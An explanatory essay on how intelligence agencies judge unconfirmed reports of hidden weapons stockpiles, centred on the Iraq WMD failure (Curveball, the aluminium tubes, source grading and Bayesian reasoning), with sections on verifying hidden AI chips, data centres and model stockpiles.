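# Unconfirmed reports of hidden stockpiles: how they are verified and the risk of acting on them, from weapons to AI

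## What counts as an unconfirmed report of a hidden stockpile

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. They made the claim in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint summary of what they believe on a subject, which also said that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented some of the same intelligence to the United Nations Security Council, and the invasion of Iraq followed in March 2003. The stockpile did not exist, and Charles Duelfer, who advised the CIA on the search after the invasion, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks after the 1991 Gulf War, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report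 by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the failure, called these assessments "all wrong".

An unconfirmed report of a hidden stockpile is a claim that a state or company secretly holds weapons (or, more recently, AI chips or trained AI models) that nobody independent of the source has yet seen. Most such claims reach a government as second-hand reports. A report is second-hand if the person who passes it on did not see the stockpile himself, or if the agency that uses it cannot question the source. Both happened with reports about Iraq. One "main source" of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke with authority on some matters and repeated what he had heard on others, according to a news account in the archive of Global Policy Forum. No American officer interviewed the informant codenamed Curveball before the war. Claims about AI can be just as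 indirect. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays a claim about a Chinese AI company from another outlet, which had it from six unnamed people.

A report can still be true despite all this. Lord Butler, who reviewed British intelligence on Iraq in 2004, rejected the idea that intelligence from a single source is always suspect (*Intelligence on Iraq's WMD*, edited text in The Independent, 2004). A second-hand report is a reason to investigate, and the strength of that reason depends on who said what to whom.

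### Stockpile, programme and intention

Whether a report counts also depends on whether the source is describing a stockpile, a programme or an intention. A stockpile is a supply that already exists, such as filled shells or crates of chips. A programme is the activity that produces it. An intention is what a leader wants to do, perhaps years from now and only if conditions allow.

Stockpiles, programmes and intentions leave different evidence. A stockpile takes up space but can sit for years without any outward sign, so the evidence for it is a sighting, a storage record or the stockpile itself. A programme is easier to notice because people have to buy equipment, hire scientists and draw power, though much of the equipment will also have lawful uses. An intention may leave only talk. The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched Iraq after the invasion, found no written plan for reviving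 the country's weapons. In the key findings of *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), it inferred Saddam Hussein's aim from interviews with his lieutenants, who had picked it up from his "infrequent, but firm, verbal comments".

By 2003 Saddam still intended to have banned weapons, but Iraq no longer had a significant stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to restore his weapons once sanctions ended, but that he had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Butler's review also found the intention without significant stocks fit for use, although it put more weight than the Survey Group did on continuing illicit research and buying. The Survey Group thought Iraq had the equipment and skill to make large quantities of mustard gas, probably within three to six months. A government might reasonably fear that capability,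 but it is not a stockpile. An informant who says that Iraq "has chemical weapons" could mean the intention, the capability or the weapons themselves.

The same mistake is easy to make with chips. In 2025 Bloomberg found from investment approvals, tenders and company filings that Chinese firms hoped to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in the Xinjiang region. US officials at the time estimated that around 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The figures are compatible because the first counts chips the firms planned to install and the second counts chips already in the country. Treating the plans as a stockpile would have overstated the number of chips in China more than fourfold, based on the officials' estimate.

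### From the source to the decision

Between a claim of this kind and a government's response lie five steps.

1. A source speaks. He may be lying, repeating hearsay or describing equipment that he does not understand.
2. An agency grades the source, asking whether he had access to what he describes and what he wants in return. It may skip the hard questions because his story fits what its analysts already believe.
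3. Analysts combine the report with others. They may fall for circular reporting, in which one original claim returns by several routes and they count it as several confirmations.
4. Someone checks. Inspectors or satellite analysts may look in the wrong place, or look after the owner has moved everything out.
5. A government acts. The doubts that the analysts wrote down may have dropped out on the way.

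At the third step, how much a new report should change an analyst's view depends on the prior probability, which is how likely the claim seemed before the report, and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ten reports from ten strangers can have a very large combined ratio, while ten from one man have roughly the ratio of his first, and it is easy to mistake one case for the other. The commission's *Case Study* found that the format of the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the agencies gave the President each morning, caused this confusion, because a steady run of items on one topic looked like growing confirmation even when they all came from a single source.

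The fourth step, checking, can be done remotely or on site. National technical means are satellites, signal interception and other ways of collecting information that don't require the consent of the state being watched. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspect site, demanded by another party to an agreement. Governments do not always wait for the result. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were still supervising the destruction of missiles when they had to leave in March 2003.

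In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons with the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that assesses intelligence for ministers. Butler's review found that the committee's papers contained warnings about how little intelligence supported some of the judgements. Ministers could read those warnings, but the public had only the dossier, which omitted them.

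### False alarms and missed programmes

An agency that has gone through these steps can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a judgement that a hidden stockpile or programme exists when it does not. A missed programme is a real hidden stockpile or programme that the agency judged absent, or far smaller than it was.

The American agencies made both errors about Iraq within twelve years. In November 1990 they had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme there and concluded that Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that the programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization", with several methods of enriching uranium under way. *Case Study* links this discovery to the false alarm of 2002. Analysts who had underrated Iraq's skill at concealment came to assume that whatever they failed to find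 was hidden.

Changing the standard of proof will not reduce both missed programmes and false alarms, because true and false reports overlap in quality. Some real programmes are so well hidden that only one poor witness ever gets out, and some invented reports are detailed and consistent, so any standard will reject some true reports and accept some false ones. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports of hidden programmes, of which 20 are true (the numbers are invented). If it believes every report from one plausible source, it might accept 18 of the true reports and 40 of the false ones, which makes 2 missed programmes and 40 false alarms. If it requires two unconnected sources, it might accept 10 true reports and 5 false ones, which makes 10 missed programmes and 5 false alarms.

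Better evidence reduces both errors because it separates true reports from false ones more sharply. This is why the commission began its account of the failure with how little the agencies had collected, before turning to how badly they had analysed it. With the evidence available, the sensible place to set the bar depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Butler's review saw grounds for scepticism about the reports of 1990 and 1991 that Iraq had plague and a powdered form of mustard agent. Those reports would have been a poor reason to start a war, but the review still considered the government right to take precautions at the time.

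### Why absence is hard to prove

One filled shell is enough to show that a country has chemical weapons, but no single observation can rule them out, because they could be hidden in any bunker, farm or riverbed.

The Iraq Survey Group had about as good a chance of proving that a hidden stockpile did not exist as anyone is likely to get. Its side controlled the territory, and the group held much of the former leadership in custody and could read captured documents. But Iraq had too many conventional munitions for the group to examine them all, so it concentrated on the most likely sites. It investigated 11 major depots with possible links to chemical weapons and found no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, the depot with the strongest supposed link.

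The group had a harder time with biological weapons. Iraq had declared 157 bombs filled with biological agent, and the group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed at least 132 of them. That left up to 25 unaccounted for, and the group was unsure that the original figure of 157 was right. Iraq had destroyed these weapons in secret in the early 1990s because it did not want to admit to having had them, but the secrecy also left it without a way to show that they were gone. It then kept giving the UN information it knew was false, so an outsider could correctly conclude that Iraq was lying and still be wrong about what it was hiding.

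Duelfer's introduction to the Survey Group's report, quoted by the British Iraq Inquiry, allows for "the possibility (though small)" that some weapons remained. Butler's review had gone further a few months earlier and said it would be rash to assert that evidence of stocks would never be found.

This is fair, but it is open to abuse. Because no search can prove absence, someone who is already convinced can treat every empty site as a sign of good hiding. The commission found that before the war some analysts had in effect begun to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. Its clearest example is the aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy, which had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies nevertheless believed that the tubes were for enriching uranium, and when Iraq explained that they were for rockets, analysts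 described the explanation as a cover story. If analysts count both a confession and a denial in favour of a theory, neither can be evidence for it.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against a report the more likely it was to find the stockpile if it had been there. An empty depot is strong evidence against a report that named that depot, but very weak evidence against a report that something is hidden somewhere in Iraq. Vague reports are therefore harder to disprove than precise ones, but that doesn't make them more credible.

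### The terms for hidden AI

Claims about hidden AI concern chips, data centres and training runs. An AI chip is a processor that can do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and a data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools such chips. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Its size is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip on sale since 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running for 90 days at 40% of that rate, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

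Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call an activity "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They avoid tying the definition to today's leading chip because today's industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. A threshold in H100-equivalents will become outdated for the same reason. They also distinguish the cluster (the computing equipment) from the data centre (the building around it). An owner can spread one cluster over many buildings, or keep an undisclosed cluster inside a publicly known building. An undeclared data centre is therefore a site with AI chips whose owner conceals its existence or purpose from the body or state that wants to know.

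A training run produces model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. A model stockpile is a set of trained models that a company or state holds without releasing or disclosing them.

Chips and buildings are bulky and countable. Bloomberg reporters used a serial number to trace one rack of restricted Nvidia hardware in Shanghai to its Taiwanese assembler, as Gettys relays in *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site*. A rack of that type can weigh more than 3,300 pounds. The serial number did not show how the rack had reached China, and Baker and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not show what its owner does with it. A training run is harder to verify than the chips. It occupies a great deal of hardware for months, but outside observers cannot see FLOP and have to infer them from the number of chips and how long they ran.

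The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Counting copies of the weights does not help much, because a new copy works as well as the original and making one leaves the original in place. The Iraq Survey Group could at least look for bomb fragments where Iraq said it had destroyed the bombs, but a company that deletes a model in front of witnesses does not show them whether other copies exist.

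Weights need chips to run on, so a state that wants to use a hidden model on a large scale still needs thousands of chips. That requirement is less of a safeguard if a model can do serious harm on a few machines, and Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether frontier AI has to run at scale to be dangerous.

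## How agencies judge a second-hand source

An agency that receives a report of a hidden stockpile has to decide how far to trust it, usually before anyone can check it. Many military and intelligence organisations, including NATO, record that decision as a letter and a number. The system is usually called the Admiralty code because Britain's Naval Intelligence Division devised it during the Second World War.

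### The letter and the number

The letter grades the source: A is completely reliable, B usually reliable, C fairly reliable, D not usually reliable and E unreliable, while F means the grader cannot judge its reliability. The number grades the information: 1 is completely credible, 2 probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful and 5 improbable, while 6 means the grader cannot judge whether it is true.

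The grader first rates the source's record with a letter. Someone who has never reported before gets an F, however impressive he seems. The grader then rates the claim with a number, by comparing it with what the agency knows from elsewhere. Under an older NATO standard, a 1 required confirmation from a different source, and a 5 could mean that the claim contradicted earlier information. A claim with nothing to compare it to gets a 6. The report then goes out marked, say, B3, and an analyst who may never have met the grader has to judge from that mark how likely the claim is to be true.

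Graders are supposed to judge the source's reliability and the information's credibility independently, because honest people repeat false rumours and liars sometimes tell the truth. But the grades have no numerical meaning. In the US Army's definitions, reproduced in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, C and D sources have both "provided valid information in the past" and differ only in whether the grader has "doubts" or "significant doubts" about them. One officer may call a source usually reliable if he is right six times in ten, while another may require nine.

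Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how intelligence analysts make judgements, pointed out a worse ambiguity. Some analysts may take a source's reliability to mean the chance that he would report a stockpile if there were one, and others the chance that there is a stockpile if he reports one. These two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a source who reports a stockpile every time anyone asks him will never miss a real one, but his reports are no evidence that one exists.

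### Whether people use the code consistently

Researchers found in 1968 that graders mostly choose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3, which suggests that they don't judge the source and the claim separately. In a US Army experiment in 1975, captains read reports with different grades and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They separately assigned a probability to each grade. In about a third of cases, their probabilities favoured the other camp or neither camp. Most captains contradicted themselves at least some of the time.

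Mandel, Irwin and colleagues studied the question again in 2023, in two small experiments with 57 intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated how likely information with a given code was to be accurate, and judged some codes twice. Their two estimates for the same code seemed closer when the letter and number agreed (A1 or E5) than when they conflicted (A5 or E1).

That result did not hold up well. Mandel's group ran larger experiments with 74 Canadian and British analysts and with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person rated six codes from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness and how likely they would be to use the information, then rated them again later in the session. The group had noticed that their earlier formula tended to give smaller errors when both answers were near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. With a formula that had a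 slight bias in the opposite direction, people were most consistent on partly mismatched codes such as A3, and the analysts were least consistent on matching ones. The 2023 data showed the same order when the group rescored them. When the group compared codes with similar average ratings, one of two tests supported the original finding. It is therefore still unclear whether clashing grades make people less consistent.

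Analysts thought that a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1) was more likely to be accurate than an improbable claim from a reliable one (A5), but when asked how trustworthy the information was, they preferred A5. The wording of the question changed which half of the code they relied on. The public's ratings followed much the same pattern, so professional experience with intelligence seemed to make little difference, although 38% of the analysts did not say that they knew the scales. Participants saw only the codes, and analysts at work have more information, but a two-character grade can't replace the reasons behind it.

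### What a grader has to find out

To have reasons worth passing on, a grader needs answers to five questions.

- Did the source have access to what he describes? He may know a building well because he worked there and still know nothing about a weapons programme inside it.
- What does he gain? The reward might be asylum, money, or a war against a government he hates.
- Who has questioned him directly? Someone who reads a summary gets the answers to another person's questions and cannot ask a follow-up.
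- Can anyone check a detail? The useful details are ones that an insider would get right and an outsider would probably get wrong.
- Has the claim changed on the way? Translators and summarisers can turn "I heard" into "I saw" without meaning to.

A source's motive to lie makes his claim weaker evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. In an invented example, suppose that a weapons programme has a prior probability of 20%, and that if it exists there is a 50% chance that an asylum seeker will describe it. If there is a 1% chance that he would make up the same story when no programme exists, the likelihood ratio is 50 and his report raises the probability to about 93%. If the hope of asylum raises that chance to 5%, the ratio falls to 10 and his report raises the probability to about 71%. His story is the same in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at the story will miss the difference.

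### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

All five questions arose over Curveball, the source of the claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants. Curveball, whose real name was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq had built several of these plants to evade inspectors, that one had begun production in 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

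German officers questioned Curveball, partly through a translator, and passed the results to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The branch sent out almost 100 reports based on his information between January 2000 and September 2001. American agents did not interview Curveball and had no direct access to his debriefers, The Independent reported from the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry. Germany's BND said that he would refuse to talk to Americans and, several times, that he spoke no English.

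Basic vetting of the source was missing at this stage. The DIA branch regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether the source was credible. But analysts could only check whether Curveball's story was consistent and technically feasible, and a trained engineer can invent a feasible machine. The presidential Silberman-Robb commission noted in 2005 that the CIA's clandestine service routinely assessed sources it could not meet. Vetting could have started with what Curveball wanted from the Germans and how his account had developed. According to later accounts, he first told the German authorities that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home, and mentioned the weapons only after he reached a refugee centre.

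In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met Curveball, but did not interview him. The meeting was for a medical test to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The test was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. The hangover was weak evidence about his honesty. His English was more important because it meant that one of the BND's reasons for refusing access was untrue, and the CIA could have asked for the real reason. The officer passed on these impressions informally, and emailed CIA supervisors about the hangover only on 4 February 2003, the day before Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council.

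Curveball had described trailers driving in and out of a particular site. The clearest warning about his account came in 2001, when two allied services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the trailers' path. American analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. Images taken over several months could have tested that idea. UN inspectors visited the site on 9 February 2003, after Powell had spoken, and found that the wall was permanent.

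In April 2002 another allied service that received Curveball's reports privately told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of what he said, given the technical detail, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Both that service and the BND continued to back him officially, so CIA analysts needed to find out what each endorsement was based on. When the Americans asked about sources who might corroborate his reports, one service declined to give details.

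### The sources who seemed to confirm him

By October 2002, analysts believed three other people had confirmed Curveball's account. Each of them had supplied only one report on mobile facilities, while Curveball had supplied about a hundred.

One source was another asylum seeker, who reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable factories and retracted the claim in October 2003. The DIA never withdrew his report. Another man described trucks and railway cars carrying fermentation equipment, but after the war the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had or was developing such vehicles.

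The third source came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. The DIA first questioned him in February 2002. The CIA and an allied service soon judged him to be a fabricator, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so. But it neither recalled his report nor attached the notice to it, so an analyst who opened the report had to remember that the warning existed and recognise the source. By July analysts were using his information again, and it went into both the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but did not realise that the material came from this man. Looking up the source would have been enough to catch the mistake.

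The analysts also had other corroboration. Imagery confirmed that some of the buildings Curveball described existed, UN inspectors had once found Iraqi documents that mentioned "mobile fermentation", and American contractors had shown that his design would work. A senior CIA operations officer who dealt with the BND objected that the evidence about places showed only that he had been to them. She was right, because anyone who had worked at a site would describe its buildings correctly whether or not it housed a weapons plant. A correct description therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for whether the plant existed. The documents are somewhat stronger evidence because they showed that Iraqis had at least considered the idea, but they did not show that anyone had built the machines.

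The estimate attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources and described Curveball as "credible", which apparently meant that his reporting was technically plausible. The Admiralty code would at least have separated the reliability of the source from the plausibility of the information. A new source whom nobody had vetted was graded F, whatever number his information deserved.

### Where the doubts stopped

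The CIA's operations officers knew how unreliable Curveball was, but they knew less than its weapons analysts about how much depended on him. In the autumn of 2002, the head of the CIA division that worked with the BND had lunch with a German representative and asked for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that his service would deny all this if anyone asked officially. The division chief reported the conversation to three offices. He thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed there were plenty of other sources.

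The operations officer who had objected to the corroboration made her case against Curveball at a meeting on 19 December. She argued that nobody had vetted him, that his stories had improved over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. The CIA's main analyst on Iraqi biological weapons replied that the reporting was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. An aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting and regarded the analyst as the expert. In his summary the next day, the aide wrote that American agencies had judged Curveball credible, and mentioned only in the question-and-answer section that the Germans might be downgrading him. The same day, the BND again refused access to Curveball but agreed to public use of his information as long as the Americans protected him.

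Accounts of what happened next conflict. The division chief said he warned McLaughlin in person before Powell's speech and, by phone the night before it, mentioned problems with the German reporting to George Tenet, the CIA's director. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denied that he and the division chief had discussed Curveball. The commission did not settle who was right. It found that criticism of Curveball grew milder when it was put in writing and as it moved up the agency. It found no evidence that the doubts reached Powell. According to the National Security Archive, both official inquiries concluded that Powell's claim about biological weapons rested mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball. Powell needed to hear that nearly all the evidence for the mobile plants came from one man, whose handlers could not verify his story.

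After the invasion, CIA analysts found Curveball's former supervisors in Baghdad, who said that the office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed it had started the secret programme. Travel records showed that he had been out of Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. By October 2003 some of the agency's analysts had concluded that he had made everything up, but managers were slow to admit it, partly because they feared having to reverse themselves twice. In March 2004 the Germans finally let CIA officers interview him. He could not explain the wall, and in May the agency withdrew his reports.

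The CIA thought that Curveball, the Iraqi defector who described mobile biological weapons labs, had lied to get asylum. In 2011 he told a British newspaper that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam's government and was proud of it. He may have had both motives, but this explanation flatters him, and he gave it eight years after the invasion. An agency deciding in 2000 whether to trust him would not have needed to know which motive was stronger.

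Some of the decisive evidence, such as the travel records and the interviews with his supervisors, was in Iraq and could not be obtained before the war. But the satellite images, the fabrication notice and his fluent English were available. They were enough to show that the agencies should not have expressed "high confidence" based on his word, although they could not have proved that Iraq had no mobile plants.

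### When an agency has to rely on someone else's source

Agencies can argue that they cannot avoid second-hand reports. Curveball had left family in Iraq, and CIA officers believed that the regime would kill them if it identified him. Allied services share what they learn on condition that the recipient protects their sources, and an agency that breaks this condition may get nothing next time. Uncertain reports from human sources can also be true. Before the Gulf War, American agencies thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In the early 1990s some human sources indicated that this estimate was much too low, and in 1995 Iraq began to admit its pre-war production, which came to 30,165 litres. If the agencies had discarded every report they could not verify, they would have lost an early warning that they had badly underestimated the programme.

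Agencies have good reason to collect and read second-hand reports, but not to treat them as though someone had tested them. A service that cannot interview a source can ask for transcripts, send written questions through his handlers or have a specialist sit in on the debriefing. On 24 January 2003, three years after Curveball's first reports and 12 days before Powell's speech, the CIA sent an urgent request for transcripts of his answers about biological weapons. The commission also thought that CIA leaders should have pushed harder for access to him, even if this considerably harmed relations with the BND. This seems right given how much depended on him, though pushing that hard over every minor source would be a poor rule. If the Germans had still refused, the Americans could have kept his reports and lowered their confidence in them.

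The commission went further, judging that being "seduced by a human source who is telling lies" is worse than having no human sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. That was probably true in this case, because before Curveball's reports, American agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, which was much closer to the truth than the later judgement that it had them. But the damage came from how much weight analysts gave his claims, and a liar's claims do much less harm when analysts treat them as leads to investigate.

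### What the reforms changed

In 2004 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the American intelligence agencies, and required it to make someone responsible for the quality of their analysis. ODNI set common standards in 2007. The 2015 versions are Intelligence Community Directive 206, which covers sourcing, and Directive 203, which covers analysis.

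Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to give a numbered endnote for each source on which a judgement depends. They should cite the most original usable source, and for allied reporting they must identify the country it came from. They also describe in words whatever affects the source's quality, such as his access, his motives and whether anyone has validated him. These descriptions can show a reader why a source is doubtful, which a letter grade can't. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. For the mobile plants, an honest summary would have shown how little evidence there was besides Curveball's.

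Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to separate intelligence from their own assumptions, consider other explanations, and explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones. Under these rules, analysts who had moved from "could have" to "has" would have had to explain that the change was mostly due to Curveball's claims. They would also have had to state their assumption that the wall was a deception, and consider that Curveball might be lying.

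The DIA changed its procedures too, and now reissues a fabricator's old reports with the warning attached. In 2005 the commission complained that the agencies still could not trace electronically which finished papers had relied on a discredited source. The endnotes make such tracing possible if people use them.

These rules do less to improve the vetting itself. Directive 206 requires analysts to take their description of an intelligence source from the original report and to give a reason if they change it substantially. If a collector has labelled an unvetted source "credible", analysts can repeat the label in the finished paper with a proper endnote. ODNI also can't make an allied service hand over a source. When an agency prepares a paper for public release, the directive requires it to remove the sourcing information, so the public gets the conclusion without the descriptions of the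 sources.

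## How separate reports become one judgement

After grading each report separately, an analyst still has to decide how likely it is that the stockpile exists, given all the reports. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, does this with one multiplication if the analyst works in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden stockpile. He then receives three reports that it does, each four times as probable if the stockpile exists as if it doesn't. If the three sources are independent, he can multiply the odds by 4 for each report. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1, 4 and finally 16, so the probability rises from 20% to 50%, 80% and finally 94%.

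If all three reports trace back to one man, only the first multiplication is legitimate and the answer is 50%. Circular reporting leads the analyst to believe he has about one chance in 17 of being wrong when he really has one in two, even if nobody has lied to him.

Sources often overlap without being identical, and even a partial overlap makes a second report much weaker evidence. For example, each report might have a 40% chance of arriving if the stockpile exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which gives the ratio of 4. If there is an even chance that the second informant is only repeating the first, then once the first report is in, the second has a 70% chance of arriving if the stockpile exists and a 55% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of about 1.3. The second report then moves the analyst from 50% to 56%, whereas an independent report would have moved him to 80%.

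### How analysts lose count

Analysts can only make this correction if they know who the sources are. That was hard before the Iraq war, as the political scientist Robert Jervis describes in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Officers at CIA headquarters removed identifying details from reports before passing them on, and descriptions of the same person could vary between reports, so analysts overestimated the number of sources. The officials who checked Colin Powell's speech to the UN apparently did not know that an important claim in it, that Iraq could make biological agents in dried form, came from a single source. Britain had five human sources on Iraq's weapons, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge.

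Some CIA officers also thought that analysts could validate Curveball by checking whether his story fitted their other information. Jervis points out that this invites circular reasoning, in which analysts trust the source because his story fits what they expect, then believe the story because they trust the source. In terms of Bayes' rule, this uses their prior probability twice, once as the starting point and again to inflate the likelihood ratio. Curveball's story may have fitted so well because he had found what he needed on the internet.

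### The estimate of October 2002

The American agencies combined their reports on Iraq in the National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They had not planned to write one, but Congress insisted, and they produced it in a rush. The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also judged, with moderate confidence, that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade.

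The agencies were fairly open in the document about how little evidence they had. They acknowledged in the first paragraph that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. They also acknowledged having "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile at the start of the sentence that puts it at between 100 and 500 metric tons. The problem was how they got from so little information to such firm conclusions.

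### Building one uncertain judgement on another

The Senate Intelligence Committee found "layering" in parts of the estimate, meaning that analysts based new assessments on earlier ones without accounting for the uncertainty in the earlier ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it is 80% likely that a country has restarted production of nerve agent, 80% likely that it has stockpiled the agent if so, and 80% likely that it has loaded the stockpile into shells if there is one. An analyst could call each step probable, but the chance that all three are true is 51%.

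In the estimate, analysts assessed that Iraq had begun making mustard gas and nerve agents again, and that it had added much of its stockpile in the past year. The second claim depended on the first, and the Iraq Survey Group found no credible sign that production had resumed.

Jervis defends part of the analysts' reasoning. A leader who is secretly making one kind of banned weapon is more likely to be making others, so evidence about biological weapons has some bearing on chemical ones, and several weak clues can add up to a strong case. But that strength has to come from the clues themselves. Curveball's reports on biological weapons apparently led the analysts of the chemical programme to raise their own estimates and become more certain of them, so one fabricator influenced two judgements that looked separate. If the chemical judgement then made the biological analysts more confident,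 they would have been counting his story as confirmation of itself. Jervis faults the agencies for not making these inferences explicit, and thinks they may not have noticed they were making them.

### Reading absence as concealment

The agencies also judged, with high confidence, that they were missing parts of Iraq's programmes, and they blamed Iraqi deception. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, but Jervis argues that analysts took the deception as a given instead of testing it as a hypothesis. In a memo, the CIA said that it was looking harder for the mobile biological plants and that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". When Saddam Hussein readmitted inspectors in autumn 2002, the agencies reasoned that he did so partly because he was confident he could hide things.

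Under Bayes' rule, if finding evidence of a programme would raise the probability that it exists, finding nothing must lower it. An analyst's probability before a search must equal the average of his possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose he is 80% sure that a programme exists and thinks a search has an even chance of finding evidence. If finding evidence would make him 95% sure, finding nothing must leave him 65% sure. If he plans to be at least 80% sure whatever the search finds, he is treating the search as uninformative and should not cite its result.

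The analysts never asked systematically what evidence a real programme would have produced. Jervis lists some signs they might have expected. If Iraq had been building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, it would have needed many components besides tubes, but there was no evidence that it was seeking them. Mobile plants full of dangerous bacteria should have had safety measures. The agencies had also made a major effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world, with negative results. Each scientist might have been lying or might not have known, but the analysts should have included their answers in the estimate.

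Intelligence agencies sometimes miss real weapons programmes. For years Western agencies did not know that the Soviet Union, and then Russia, had kept up a biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty, and they missed Albania's chemical weapons. These cases are a good reason to treat a failed search as weak evidence against a programme, but not to treat it as evidence for one.

The difficulty was partly practical. CIA officers rarely pressed sources on what they had *not* seen, and a report that a well-placed person knew of no weapons was unlikely to circulate widely. When the Senate committee asked for such negative evidence, the agencies struggled to produce it because they had no simple way to find it in their files.

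### The aluminium tubes

The tubes were the main evidence for the nuclear judgement. Most agencies called Iraq's attempts to buy them, along with some other purchases, "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its enrichment effort. All the agencies agreed that about 25,000 centrifuges based on tubes of that size could produce roughly two bombs' worth of uranium a year. That estimate concerned what Iraq could do with the tubes, but the agencies had to establish why it was buying them. Jervis found that people on the two sides of the dispute sometimes talked past each other because they didn't keep these questions separate. The claim that the tubes were suited only to centrifuges made the greatest impression but had the least support.

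How strong the purchase was as evidence of a centrifuge programme depended on how likely Iraq was to buy the same tubes for rockets. To use invented figures, if a country with a centrifuge programme had a 60% chance of ordering them and a country with only a rocket programme had a 50% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2 and the order would be almost no evidence of centrifuges. If the second figure were 2%, because rocket engineers would hardly ever choose such tubes, the ratio would be 30. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which should have known, advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rocket bodies, but it had overlooked the Italian rocket that the Iraqis were copying.

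The secrecy of the purchase misled analysts in the same way. Iraq bought the tubes through intermediaries, and most agencies took this as a sign of a nuclear purpose. The Department of Energy objected that UN resolutions also barred Iraq from importing such material for conventional weapons, so Iraq had to buy it secretly for either purpose. Iraq even used front companies to buy legitimate goods.

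The Energy Department, whose experts knew centrifuges, concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to them and probably had no part in a nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) accepted that technical judgement and added that Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes, had tested them in ways that did not suggest centrifuges, and was unusually careless about hiding the purchase. INR thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that efforts to make 81-mm rockets best explained the order.

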